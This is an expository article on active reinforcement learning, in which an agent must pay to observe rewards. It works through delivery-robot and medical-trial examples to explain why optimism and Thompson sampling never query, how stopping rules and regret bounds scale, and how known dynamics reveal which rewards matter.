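# Paying to learn rewards versus exploring unknown dynamics in reinforcement learning

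## What an agent sees for free and what it must pay to see

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent tries an action, observes what happens, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. At first it does not know how its surroundings respond to its actions or which outcomes earn reward. In the usual setting, it learns about both at every step.

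In many applications, the reward comes from a person who has to judge what the agent did, and that person's time costs money. The agent's sensors still show it where each action led, but it learns how good the action was only if someone pays for a judgement. Active reinforcement learning studies agents in this position. At each step, the agent must also decide whether to pay to see the reward, and standard exploration methods don't handle this extra decision well.

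### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries one parcel from a depot to an office each morning, and its owner rates what it does from 0 to 1. The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) defines its parts roughly as follows.

A state is the situation the robot is in, which can be at the depot, at the front door or at a locked gate. An action is something it can do there. It can leave the depot by the corridor, which always leads to the front door, or by the courtyard, which leads to the front door on 80% of mornings and to the locked gate on the other 20%. At the front door it can hand the parcel to the receptionist or leave it on the mat. At the gate it can wait or turn back, and the parcel stays undelivered either way. The owner gives a reward of 0 for the trip itself,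 0.9 on average for handing the parcel over, 0.4 for leaving it on the mat and 0 for either action at the gate.

The percentages are the dynamics, written P(s′ | s, a), which is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The ratings are the reward function, r(s, a). The process is "Markov" because both depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

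A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. An episode is one run from start to finish, here one morning of H = 2 steps. The value of a policy is its average total reward per episode. "Corridor, then hand over" has value 0.9. "Courtyard, then hand over" has value 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, where 0.8 comes from the dynamics and 0.9 from the reward function.

Regret measures what ignorance costs. It adds up, over T episodes, the gap between the value V* of the best policy and the value of the policy the agent used in episode t:

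Regret(T) = Σ (V* − V of the policy in episode t), for t = 1 to T.

A robot that takes the courtyard route for ten mornings and hands over the parcel whenever it gets through has a regret of 10 × 0.18 = 1.8. If the agent must pay to see rewards, its regret also includes those payments.

### Two unknown tables

Before its first morning, the delivery robot knows neither the dynamics nor the rewards. With S states and A actions, the reward function is a table of S × A numbers, and the dynamics are a table of S × A probability distributions over the S possible next states. The robot therefore has 6 rewards and 18 probabilities to learn. With S = 100 and A = 4, there would be 400 rewards and 40,000 probabilities, of which 39,600 are independent because each distribution must sum to 1.

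The dynamics table is larger by a factor of S, but learning it need not take S times as much data. A robot can usually reach only a few places in one step, so most of the 40,000 entries are zero. The agent also doesn't need the full distribution over next states to choose an action. For each action, it needs only one number, the average value of the states that the action leads to. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, use this fact in their algorithm, which tracks the uncertainty in the value of each action directly instead of in each transition probability. Over long runs, this reduces the growth of regret with the number of states from S to √S. This saving requires a reward function to plan for, which an agent does not have in reward-free exploration, where it gathers data on the dynamics before anyone has specified a reward.

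Azar and colleagues treat the reward function as known, and remark that extending the method to unknown rewards "poses no real difficulty". Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) still follow this convention in *Closing the Log Gap*, giving their learner the full reward table and hiding only the transitions and the starting distribution. This is a fair simplification in the ordinary setting, where each visit to a state and action yields one sample of the next state and one of the reward. An agent that gathers enough data to learn the dynamics also learns the reward table, which is smaller. The simplification is no longer harmless when a visit doesn't show the reward.

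### Why optimism works when rewards are free

Most methods with strong guarantees explore by optimism, which means the agent acts as if each uncertain quantity had the best value the data still allow. This is easiest to see in the multi-armed bandit, a decision process with one state and one step per episode. In the protocol described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), the algorithm picks one of K options, or "arms", in each of T rounds and observes only that arm's reward.

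Suppose the robot already stands at the front door every morning and has only to choose between the receptionist and the mat. Individual ratings vary around their averages of 0.9 and 0.4, which the robot does not know. A standard optimistic rule is UCB1, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". In the version that *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents, the robot computes a ceiling for each arm in round t,

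ceiling = average rating so far + √(3 ln t / 2N),

where N is the number of times it has tried that arm, and then picks the arm with the higher ceiling. It begins by trying each once. Say the first handover earns 0.9 and the first parcel on the mat 0.4. The next rounds could go like this:

| Round | Ceiling, receptionist | Ceiling, mat | Choice | Rating seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.18 | 1.68 | receptionist | 0.7 |
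| 4 | 1.82 | 1.84 | mat | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.90 | 1.45 | receptionist | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1.78 | 1.51 | receptionist | … |

(The ceilings exceed 1, the highest possible rating, because the formula is very cautious when data are few. Only their order matters.)

In round 4 the robot picks the mat, the worse arm, because its one earlier rating leaves room for the mat to be very good. The robot loses reward, but the new rating of 0.3 lowers the mat's ceiling from 1.84 to 1.45, and in round 5 the robot goes back to the receptionist. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains why optimism works in general: either the optimistic guess is right and the agent earns a large reward, or it is wrong and the agent soon has the data to discard it. Hoeffding's inequality, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) includes among its tools, shows how quickly data can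 rule out a wrong guess. For ratings between 0 and 1, the true average exceeds the observed average of 100 ratings by more than 0.12 with probability at most 5%, and four times as many ratings halve that margin.

This limits the number of mistakes. If the two averages differ by Δ, the robot stops choosing the worse arm after about 6 ln T / Δ² tries, unless one of its confidence intervals misses the true average, which is rare. Here Δ is 0.5, so over 1,000 mornings the robot leaves at most 166 parcels on the mat and loses at most 83 of the 900 points that the receptionist would have earned. Over 10,000 mornings the limit rises only to 222 parcels. A cruder robot could try both options equally often for a fixed period and then commit to the one with the higher average. It would keep using the mat long after the ratings had made clear that the mat was worse, and Slivkins derives a worst-case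 regret for this scheme that grows as T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor.

The same idea carries over to problems with many states. UCBVI, an algorithm by Azar and colleagues, adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action in each state, and the bonus shrinks roughly as 1/√N with the number of visits N. The agent then plans backwards from the last step of the episode, so a rarely visited place can have a high estimated value even from several steps away. If the delivery robot has seldom taken the courtyard, the bonus sends it there until it has a good estimate of how often the gate is locked. When the rewards and dynamics may differ from step to step, no algorithm can guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than √(H³SAT). Zamir and colleagues reach this limit, up to a constant factor, once the number of episodes is large enough. Their method still uses bonuses on actions, but it lets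 the agent's estimates fall slightly below the true values, within a controlled margin, which shows that strict optimism isn't necessary.

The main alternative to optimism is Thompson sampling, which Thompson proposed in 1933 and which *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025) credits as the first bandit algorithm. The agent keeps a probability for every possible version of the world, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and acts optimally for that version. In a problem with several steps, it keeps the same draw for a whole episode. If the robot currently gives the mat a one-in-five chance of being the better option, it leaves the parcel there on about one morning in five, and less often as evidence against the mat accumulates.

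Both methods are rules for choosing actions. They don't cover whether to look at the result, because in ordinary reinforcement learning the agent sees it anyway.

### Paying to see the reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), which first appeared at a 2016 workshop, made observing the reward a separate decision. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) states the problem for an agent that knows the states, the actions, the length of an episode and a fixed query cost c > 0, but not the dynamics or the reward function.

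1. The agent chooses an action and also chooses whether to query, that is, whether to pay to see the reward for that action.
2. The environment produces a reward, which counts towards the agent's total in every case. If the agent queried, it sees the reward and pays c. If not, it sees a blank.
3. The agent sees the next state, and pays nothing for it.

Write i = 1 for a step with a query and i = 0 for a step without one. The quantity the agent tries to maximise is

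Return = Σ (r − c·i), over all steps.

Suppose the delivery robot makes three deliveries with ratings of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, and queries the first two at c = 0.1 each. Its return is 2.2 − 0.2 = 2.0. The third rating counts in full although the robot never learns it. A parcel on the mat annoys the owner whether or not the robot asks about it, so the agent cannot avoid a bad reward by not querying it. The best policy would have earned 2.7 with no queries, so the regret is 0.7, of which 0.5 comes from the parcel on the mat and 0.2 from the queries.

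If the query cost c is tiny, the agent can query every time and run any ordinary algorithm. If c is large compared with all the reward still available, the agent should never query and should act on its initial beliefs. The hard cases lie in between, where only some rewards are worth querying. Optimism doesn't help the agent choose which ones, because an agent that plans as though its optimistic guesses were true assigns no value to checking them.

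The two unknown tables differ at the third step because, as Krueger and colleagues point out, the agent can learn the dynamics without paying any query cost. A robot that never asked for a rating would still learn, after enough mornings, that the courtyard ends at a locked gate one time in five, but it would not learn whether anyone minds. The dynamics table, the larger of the two, is therefore free of query costs, but learning it still takes steps, and each step earns some reward, perhaps a poor one, which counts towards the return.

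Krueger and colleagues simplify further by assuming that the reward appears immediately after a query and that the agent may ask only about the action it has just taken. They concede that the first assumption is awkward, because keeping a person on call to answer immediately is expensive. Other schemes drop the second assumption and let the agent store its experience and pay for ratings of selected steps later.

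The name "active reinforcement learning" has also been used for other problems. Epshteyn, Vogel and DeJong (2008), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, used it for an agent that starts from an expert's rough model and first explores the transitions and rewards whose values could most easily change the best policy. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, by Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), the agent receives its reward at every step and pays to observe the state rather than the reward.

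### Where the price comes from

An agent doesn't need to pay for rewards when a programmer can write down the reward function, because the computer can evaluate it as often as needed. Payment matters when nobody can write the function down. Krueger and colleagues give driving in a busy city and holding a conversation as examples. People judge these by notions such as safety and enjoyment, which are hard to turn into a formula but fairly easy to apply to a particular case. A person can then rate what the agent does as it happens. This is much less work than specifying a reward for every possible situation, because the person rates only the situations the agent gets into, but every rating takes some of that person's time.

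Recent work on learning from human feedback starts from the same constraint. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that learn from a person's choice between two attempts at a task, and notes that asking for a judgement in every round, as existing approaches do, is impractical in real applications. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on robot learning, assigns a cost c > 0 to each request for a human correction, to reflect the person's limited time and attention, and also caps the number of requests. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) compares simple rules for allocating a limited budget of reward labels. No rule was best across all the test problems, and with small budgets the agent's value estimates were largely inaccurate.

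An agent with a budget of 500 labels has no reason to leave any unused, but an agent that pays for each label should stop as soon as the next one is worth less than it costs. To make that comparison, someone has to express a minute of an expert's time in the same units as the reward. That conversion would be rather arbitrary for the delivery robot. It is easier where the expert's time and the reward both already have a value in money, or something close to it. In an example from Schulze and Evans, a medical trial compares two cheap treatments, and doctors charge £5,000 per patient to evaluate whether the treatment worked.

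## A trial of two treatments: why optimism never pays for a result

In the medical trial that Schulze and Evans describe, each evaluation costs £5,000. After 200 patients, the two treatments' average results differ only slightly, and the organisers have to decide whether to keep paying for evaluations. The trial has no dynamics to learn, because each patient receives one treatment and that choice has no effect on the next patient. The trial is therefore a two-armed bandit, and it shows the effect of a query cost when only the rewards are unknown.

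The cost and the reward need a common unit. Let the reward be 1 if the treatment cures the patient and 0 otherwise, and suppose the organisers value a cure at £10,000. Then c = 0.5. For each patient, the agent chooses treatment A or B, with or without an evaluation. A cure counts towards the total whether or not it is evaluated.

### Why the optimist never asks

Let m be the number that an agent uses as the value of treatment A. It could be an average, an average plus a bonus, or a guess. The two ways of giving treatment A then have these values:

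A with an evaluation: m − c

A without an evaluation: m

The difference is exactly c, whatever m is. An optimistic bonus raises m, but it raises both lines by the same amount. The same holds for treatment B, so the option with the highest value is always one without an evaluation. The agent takes it, sees a blank and has no new data, and for the next patient the comparison comes out the same way. (In UCB1 the ceilings also creep up with time, but again this affects both lines equally.)

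Suppose treatment A cures 20% of patients and B cures 80%, and an optimistic agent starts with a value of 1 for both and happens to pick A. If results were free, a few failures would lower A's value below B's. If each result has a price, the agent never pays for one, so A's value stays at 1 and it gives A to everyone. Over 1,000 patients, it cures about 600 fewer than it would have with B. Schulze and Evans make the same argument for problems with many states. An agent that knows its environment has no reason to query, and an optimistic agent plans as if its optimistic model of the environment were correct, so it doesn't query either.

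Thompson sampling fails for the same reason. The agent draws a pair of cure rates and treats them as known, so an evaluation would cost c and give it no information. It therefore never pays for one, its beliefs never change, and it keeps drawing from the same distribution. If it started with no preference between the treatments, it keeps giving each to about half the patients.

Some agents don't model the world. They keep a running estimate of each option's value and adjust it after each experience, a method called temporal-difference learning. Such an agent correctly finds that a treatment with an evaluation is worth less than the same treatment without one, so it learns to avoid evaluations. If it sometimes picks options at random, it will still pay for an evaluation now and then, but how often it does so won't depend on how much it still has to learn.

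An evaluation is worth paying for only if it may change how the agent treats later patients. All three methods leave out this benefit because they compute values for a fixed world in which the agent's beliefs never change. To include it, the agent has to plan over its own future beliefs, for example by planning to give B from now on if this patient recovers and to try A if not. Krueger and colleagues note that the exact calculation is possible for two treatments with outcomes of cure or failure, but the number of belief states grows as the fourth power of the number of patients. For 10,000 patients, there are about 10¹⁶ belief states.

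Schulze and Evans approximate the calculation by simulating possible futures. They tested this approach on the trial above, with cure rates of 20% and 80%, c = 0.5 and at most 40 patients. Giving the better treatment instead of a random one gains 0.3 cures per patient, so the total cost of three queries, 1.5, is recovered after five later patients. An existing simulation method called BAMCP hardly ever queried and did little better than chance. In most of its simulated futures, the agent queried a result and then failed to use it, so querying appeared wasteful. Their improved version, BAMCP++, lets the simulated agent learn from the results it queries. With more than about 15 patients, its return was close to that of an agent that makes three queries and is otherwise perfect. With 12 patients, a perfect planner would still have queried, but BAMCP++ did not reliably identify querying as worthwhile.

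### A bonus for asking

An obvious repair is to put a bonus on the query itself. The agent adds β/√N to the value of an evaluated treatment, where N is the number of times it has already evaluated that treatment and β is a constant. It then prefers the evaluation as long as

β/√N > c, which means N < (β/c)².

With β = 5 and c = 0.5, the agent buys the first 100 results of any treatment it keeps using. It does learn something, but it buys the same number of results however many patients are left. If there are only 100 patients, it may buy every result, spend the equivalent of 50 cures, and have nobody left to benefit. If there are a million, it stops buying results while the two cure rates may still differ by several percentage points, which could mean tens of thousands of lost cures.

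The bonus also doesn't depend on whether another result could change a decision. Suppose B has cured 30 patients out of 30 and A none out of 30. Nobody would seriously expect further results to favour A, yet the agent spends £350,000 on another 70 evaluations of B.

The closest published method is probably the "First-N" rule, which queries each action in each state on its first N visits. Schulze and Evans use it for comparison. It did well in their tests once they had tuned N, but they attribute this partly to the test problems. All rewards were 0 or 1, which limits the noise, and the differences between actions were rarely very small. An action with much noisier rewards than the others would need many more queries, but First-N uses the same N for every action.

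Optimism can still help choose which treatment to evaluate next, as long as a separate rule decides when to stop buying results. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) build several methods this way in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*. UCB chooses the arm, and another rule decides whether to pay for the result, which they call a label. Once an agent has stopped buying labels, it should also stop being optimistic about arms. As Krueger and colleagues point out, giving a patient the treatment that looks worse makes no sense unless the agent will observe the result.

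But the stopping rule must suit the way the agent picks arms. Tucker and colleagues tried using UCB to pick the arm and buying labels until the two arms' confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This did about as badly as buying a label in every round. UCB rarely picks the arm that looks worse, so that arm's interval stays wide and keeps overlapping the other. The method improved when the agent evaluated whichever of the two leading arms had fewer labels. This makes sense because UCB is designed to limit the reward lost by picking the worse arm. When labels are expensive, that loss is smaller than the cost of a label, which is the same for either arm.

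### Asking first and then committing

Suppose the agent treats a patient without querying the result. It then faces the next patient with the same information as before and one fewer patient to use it on. Krueger and colleagues argue that if a query wasn't worthwhile before, it can't be worthwhile now. The best strategy is therefore to query for a while and then never again.

Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, turn this into a theorem that covers every strategy, including those that query at irregular intervals or at random. They show how to rearrange any strategy into two phases without increasing its expected regret on any bandit problem. The new agent runs the old strategy as a simulation. Whenever the old strategy would buy a label, the new agent gives that treatment to the next patient and buys the result. Whenever the old strategy would skip the label, the new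 agent only notes which treatment the old strategy would have given. The old strategy would have learned nothing from the skipped rounds, so the simulation can continue without them.

When the simulation ends, the new agent has a list of the treatments that the old strategy gave to patients it didn't evaluate. The new agent picks one entry at random and gives that treatment to all the remaining patients. Suppose the old strategy evaluates three patients out of ten, and gives treatment B to five of the other seven and A to two. The new agent evaluates its first three patients, then gives the other seven all B with probability 5/7 or all A with probability 2/7. On average, five of them receive B, the same as under the old strategy.

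The proof requires cure rates to stay constant and patients to be interchangeable. If patients differ in age or medical history, an unusual one may arrive late, and the agent may then have reason to start buying labels again. In problems with several states, the agent must also decide in which states to buy labels, since in some they are never worth buying.

### The price of a good decision

How many labels should the agent buy before it commits? Tucker and colleagues start from an ordinary bandit algorithm whose regret over n rounds, with every reward visible, is at most K√n. (K is a constant that depends on the algorithm and the problem. It is not the number of arms here.) The average regret per round is then K/√n. They assume that after the labels stop the agent does no worse per round than it did on average while it was learning, which holds for UCB and Thompson sampling. Over T rounds,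 the total regret is at most

cn + K√n + (T − n) K/√n = cn + TK/√n.

More labels raise the first term and lower the second. Setting the derivative c − TK/(2n^(3/2)) to zero gives

n = (TK/2c)^(2/3).

At this point the second term is exactly twice the first, so the total is 3cn, or

regret ≈ 1.89 × c^(1/3) × (KT)^(2/3).

If observing rewards were free, the bound would be K√T. The table gives the bound for T = 10,000 patients and K = 1. An evaluation costs £5,000, so the three positive costs in the table correspond to a cure worth £10,000, £2,500 and £100.

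| Query cost c | Labels bought | Spent on labels | Lost through worse treatment | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 464 | 232 | 464 | 696 |
| 2 | 184 | 368 | 737 | 1,105 |
| 50 | 22 | 1,077 | 2,154 | 3,232 |

Raising the cost of a label from c = 2 to c = 50, a factor of 25, only triples the regret, because the agent buys far fewer labels and accepts more mistakes. At very low costs, here below c = 0.005, the formula gives more labels than there are patients, and the agent should evaluate everyone.

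The formula also shows why the query bonus β should not be fixed. The right number of labels grows as T^(2/3), so β would have to grow as T^(1/3) and depend on c as well. Tuning β this way would give a reasonable number of labels, but it requires working out that number first.

The table uses K = 1 for convenience, but the constants that theory can guarantee are much larger. In their two-armed tests, Tucker and colleagues use a K of about 37 at T = 10,000. With that K and c = 1, the agent would request roughly 3,200 labels, about a third of the maximum. This "Fixed-N" method has a solid guarantee, but it doesn't use the results to decide whether to stop sooner.

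### Where the exponent comes from

The change from T^(1/2) to T^(2/3) comes from treatments with nearly equal cure rates. To tell apart two cure rates that differ by Δ, an agent needs on the order of 1/Δ² results. When results are free, each trial of the worse treatment adds only Δ to the regret, so the whole comparison adds about Δ × 1/Δ² = 1/Δ. An agent that doesn't compare the treatments risks a regret of TΔ. These two regrets are equal when Δ = 1/√T, which is the hardest case and gives a regret of about √T.

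When every result costs c, comparing the treatments is expensive even if the difference between them, Δ, is small. The agent pays about c/Δ² to find out which treatment is better, and risks losing TΔ over T patients if it doesn't. These amounts are equal when Δ = (c/T)^(1/3), which gives a regret of c^(1/3)T^(2/3). This is the hardest difference for the agent, and in the trial, with c = 0.5 and 10,000 patients, it is about 3.7 percentage points.

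Tucker and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate. They imagine a set of coins, one of which is slightly biased, and show that an agent with few labels picks the biased coin hardly more often than it would if all the coins were fair, so it must either buy more labels or lose reward. As written, their bound is positive only with more than six coins, so it doesn't cover a trial of two treatments. Schur and colleagues give a proof that covers two or more arms when the noise in the rewards is normally distributed.

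These are worst-case rates. If the difference Δ between the treatments stays fixed while the number of patients T grows, Schur and colleagues show that regret need only grow as ln T, as with free rewards, but with a larger constant. For two treatments, the constant is proportional to (Δ + 2c)/Δ². With c = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, this is 11 times the constant for free rewards.

### When the trial should stop

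Suppose the trial's organisers have evaluated each treatment on 100 patients, both cured about half, and they have no other reason to favour one. They are deciding whether to buy another 200 evaluations for £1 million. On the usual normal approximation, these would raise the expected cure rate of the treatment they finally choose by about 0.02, worth about £200 for each later patient. They should pay only if more than about 5,000 patients are still to come.

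The agent should value the 200 evaluations together. Suppose A has cured 10 patients out of 20 and B has cured 8 out of 20. One more cure would raise B only to 43%, still below A's 50%, and one more failure would lower A only to 48%, still above B's 40%. No single result can change the choice, so an agent that looks one step ahead values the next result at zero and stops, although 20 more results could easily reverse the order. Krueger and colleagues warn that this makes greedy rules stop too early.

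Their own rule, the "mind-changing cost heuristic", estimates how many labels in a row it would take to change the agent's mind. The agent requests a label only if the total cost of those labels is less than a set fraction of the regret it expects from committing now. They tested the rule over 10,000 rounds at c = 2 and c = 50. It never quite beat the best competing method, but it was more robust to changes in the cost. Two of the competing methods ignored the cost.

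The main stopping rule of Tucker and colleagues, "Worth-it-Width", comes with a guarantee. The agent keeps a confidence interval for each arm and treats the arm with the highest lower end as its safe choice. It commits when the intervals show that this arm is the best, or when no other arm could be better by more than

w = (8c ln(2kT/δ) / T)^(1/3),

where k is the number of arms and δ the permitted probability of an error. This width is where the maximum cost of telling two arms apart equals the cost of choosing the wrong one for all T rounds. For the trial with c = 0.5, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.5, w is about 0.165. If the treatments are really equal, the intervals become that narrow only after some 3,300 evaluations of each. The rule is safe but very cautious.

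A third method, "Delta Max Regret", also compares costs and benefits one label at a time, but it measures the benefit using an upper bound on regret rather than the agent's current best guess. The agent buys a label if this would lower the bound, summed over all the remaining rounds, by at least c. This avoids the greedy mistake because another label nearly always narrows an interval a little, even when it can't change the current choice.

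In tests with two arms and c = 1, Delta Max Regret did at least as well as Worth-it-Width and clearly better when the arms were close. Neither it nor the mind-changing heuristic was best in every case. The heuristic commits earlier and picks the wrong arm more often, which matters much less in a short trial than in a long one. With their normal settings, the theoretical rules are of little use in very short trials. Tucker and colleagues repeated the 40-patient test of Schulze and Evans in their supplementary material, and their own methods did worse than chance until they set δ to values that make no sense as probabilities. The mind-changing heuristic beat BAMCP++ in the same test with far less computation.

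Tucker and colleagues also adapted Delta Max Regret to problems where the rounds differ, so the agent can buy labels for informative rounds and skip the rest. On records of Yahoo visitors' clicks on news articles, with label costs of 0.01 and 0.1, it earned as much as a linear model given all the data for free.

### When some results cost more than others

So far every label has had the same price, but Schur and colleagues let the price differ between arms, as when one treatment needs a blood test and the other a scan. If the arms are unrelated, the lowest possible regret grows as T^(2/3) times the cube root of the sum of the prices. Suppose evaluations of B cost £500 instead of £5,000, while A's price stays at £5,000. The sum falls by 45%, but its cube root falls by only 18%. The agent can't learn from B's results alone whether A is better, so it still has to buy A's more expensive ones.

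This changes if the arms resemble each other, for instance because they are different doses of one drug. If one dose is expensive to evaluate, the agent can then estimate its effect from doses on either side that are cheaper to evaluate. Schur and colleagues' method for this, C3-GP, compares the current safe choice with each possible challenger. A challenger's score rises with how much it might improve on the safe choice and falls with the cost of its label. The agent stops buying labels when no challenger scores above a threshold.

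C3-GP and a simpler variant had lower regret than two older methods, Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width, on simulated problems with 50 related arms and 2,000 rounds, and on data from a power plant with label costs between 1 and 5. This is unsurprising, because the older methods assume equal prices, so the comparison had to make them plan as if every arm had the highest price. In an example designed so that the expensive arms were easy to predict from cheap ones, the regret of C3-GP hardly changed as the highest price rose, while that of the other methods increased. It is not known whether any method could do substantially better for related arms.

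Two related problems differ in what the agent may buy. *Expert Advice with Costly Observations* (Reyzin, Saha and Wu, 2026) studies an agent that chooses which advisers to consult when each charges a different fee. In *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025), the agent may buy the results of several arms in one round, including arms it didn't use. The trial doesn't allow buying results for unused arms, since a patient who took treatment A can't show what B would have done.

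### Partial monitoring

The paid trial belongs to a broader class of problems called partial monitoring. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) defines it as a repeated game in which the learner chooses an action and the environment produces an outcome. Together these determine a loss and a feedback signal, which need not reveal the loss. In the trial, the feedback is the result if the agent paid for it and a blank otherwise.

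*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) proved that when there are only two possible outcomes, and apart from some degenerate cases, the worst-case regret of the best algorithm can grow in only four ways. Later work extended the result to any finite number of outcomes. The trial can fall into any of the four classes, depending on its rules:

| Class | Regret | Example |
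|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | One treatment is known to be the best |
| Easy | √T | Every result is free |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | Results cost c |
| Hopeless | T | Nobody can evaluate the patients |

*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains the two middle classes by how much the learner gives up for information, which is little in an easy game and a lot in a hard one. When results are free, the agent compares two good treatments by using them, and each use loses at most the small difference between them. When the agent must pay for results, it learns only from evaluations, each of which is worse than the best action by at least c, however close the treatments are.

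The classification does not depend on the size of c. A trial is "hard" whether each evaluation costs £5 or £5,000, and Krueger and colleagues note that standard partial monitoring algorithms do not account for the difference. The factor c^(1/3) therefore had to be worked out separately.

### Optimism can fail even when rewards are free

In *The End of Optimism?*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) found a related failure in a bandit where the agent sees every reward. It can be retold with two drugs, X and Y. A patient's response is the dose of X times its effect plus the dose of Y times its effect, plus noise. The doctor can give a full dose of X, a full dose of Y, or a mixture of 0.99 doses of X and 0.02 doses of Y. The true effect is 1 for X and 0 for Y, so the average responses to the three treatments are 1, 0 and 0.99.

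The mixture beats pure X only if Y has an effect greater than 0.5. The quick way to find out is to give some patients pure Y. This is bad for those patients, but it measures Y's effect directly, whereas in the mixture Y's contribution is very small compared with the noise. An optimist gives pure Y only while Y could still be better than X, that is, while its effect could be greater than 1. Once the data rule that out, the optimist stops giving pure Y, even though the effect could still be between 0.5 and 1. To find out whether it is, the optimist must give the mixture to a very large number of patients.

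For a long trial with these doses, the formulas of Lattimore and Szepesvári give a regret of about 8 ln T for the best possible agent and about 200 ln T for the best agent that can't use pure Y. They also prove that the optimist's regret can exceed the best possible regret by any factor, if the mixture is close enough to X. Thompson sampling has the same weakness, because draws in which Y beats X soon become too rare.

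This failure is milder than the one in the paid trial. The optimist still finds the right treatment eventually, and its worst-case regret is close to the best possible. An optimist that has to pay for results learns nothing and keeps losing reward at the same rate forever. But in both problems, the agent needs to take an action it already knows is poor, and optimism gives it no reason to do so.

Unlike optimism, information-directed sampling can favor an evaluation even though it lowers the immediate return. The agent prefers actions with a small squared expected loss of reward per unit of information gained. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) proves that this approach reaches the best possible growth rate, up to logarithmic factors, in each of the four classes when the number of actions is finite. In simulations on the three-arm example, *Indexed Minimum Empirical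 Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) found that a simpler rule based on a similar ratio did about as well as information-directed sampling, and much better than either optimism or Thompson sampling.

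## Two forked paths: how the dynamics show which rewards are worth buying

In the medical trial, every result helped compare the two treatments. In a problem with several steps, some rewards don't affect any choice, and an agent that knows the dynamics can often tell which ones before paying to learn any of them. Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small deterministic environments, Late Fork and Early Fork. In both, only one state, the fork, offers more than one action.

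In Late Fork, the agent follows one path and comes to the fork at the end. Suppose there are four steps before the fork, with average rewards r₁ to r₄, and the two actions at the fork earn a and b on average. The agent can choose between two policies:

left at the fork: r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + a

right at the fork: r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + b

The two policies' returns differ by a − b, because the shared steps earn the same under both, whether that is a lot or very little. Suppose the agent wants three queries of each reward it looks at, with a query cost of c = 0.5. Querying all six actions costs 6 × 3 × 0.5 = 9, and querying only the two at the fork costs 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. Spending the extra 6 to query the other four actions would help the agent estimate how good its episodes are, but wouldn't help it improve them.

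In Early Fork, the agent chooses at the start and then follows a separate path to the end. With three steps on each branch there are again six rewards, and the difference between the two policies is

(a₁ + a₂ + a₃) − (b₁ + b₂ + b₃).

All six rewards now matter. An agent that queried only the two actions at the fork might pick a branch that starts well and ends badly. Three queries of each reward cost 9, as before, but knowing the dynamics no longer lets the agent skip any of them. Comparing the branches is also harder because the noise in all six estimates adds up. If all the rewards are equally noisy, the agent needs nine queries of each to compare the branches as precisely as three queries of each compare the two actions in Late Fork. That makes 54 queries instead of 6, at a cost of 27.

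The agent may be able to stop sooner, depending on the rewards it has already seen. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent knows that the first two steps earn 0.9 each on the left branch and 0.1 each on the right, the left branch leads by 1.6. The last reward on each branch can change this lead by at most 1, so the agent doesn't need to query either one.

### Unavoidable actions

The four shared steps in Late Fork are unavoidable actions. An action is unavoidable if every policy takes it equally often, on average, in an episode. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the opening position in chess, which occurs exactly once in every game, so a reward attached to it can't favour one way of playing over another. It isn't enough for every policy to take the action at least once. If every route passes a toll gate but one route passes it twice, the toll affects the choice of route.

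The value of a policy is the sum of all rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy collects it. If f(s, a) is the average number of times per episode that a policy takes action a in state s, and f′(s, a) is the same number for another policy, then

difference in value = Σ [f(s, a) − f′(s, a)] × r(s, a).

An agent that knows the dynamics can compute the numbers in the square brackets without seeing any reward. For an unavoidable action, the bracket is always zero. The delivery robot hands over a parcel every morning if it takes the corridor and on 80% of mornings if it takes the courtyard, so the bracket for the handover is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. With a reward of 0.9, the corridor is better by 0.18. If the gate were never locked, the bracket would be zero, and the robot could choose between the routes without knowing the reward for a handover.

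An agent that only wants a good policy can therefore leave much of the reward function unknown. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines which changes to a reward function leave the best policies the same. Some changes are harmless in every environment, others only under particular dynamics. Suppose the owner rates a trip through the courtyard 0.5 when the robot gets through and 0 when it ends up at the gate. If the gate is locked on 20% of mornings, the average rating is 0.4. Ratings of 0.25 for getting through and 1 for ending up at the gate would give the same average, so confusing the two sets of ratings would do no harm. If the gate were locked half the time, the averages would be 0.25 and 0.625, and confusing them could send the robot down the wrong route.

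Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, measured how many questions this can save when the dynamics are known in advance. Their program asks a person "is this reward at least b?" and keeps a lower and an upper bound for each reward. It chooses which reward to ask about by multiplying the gap between the reward's bounds by how often the current policy, or its strongest rival, takes the corresponding action. One test, on sharing computing resources between two servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. The policy's regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the combinations.

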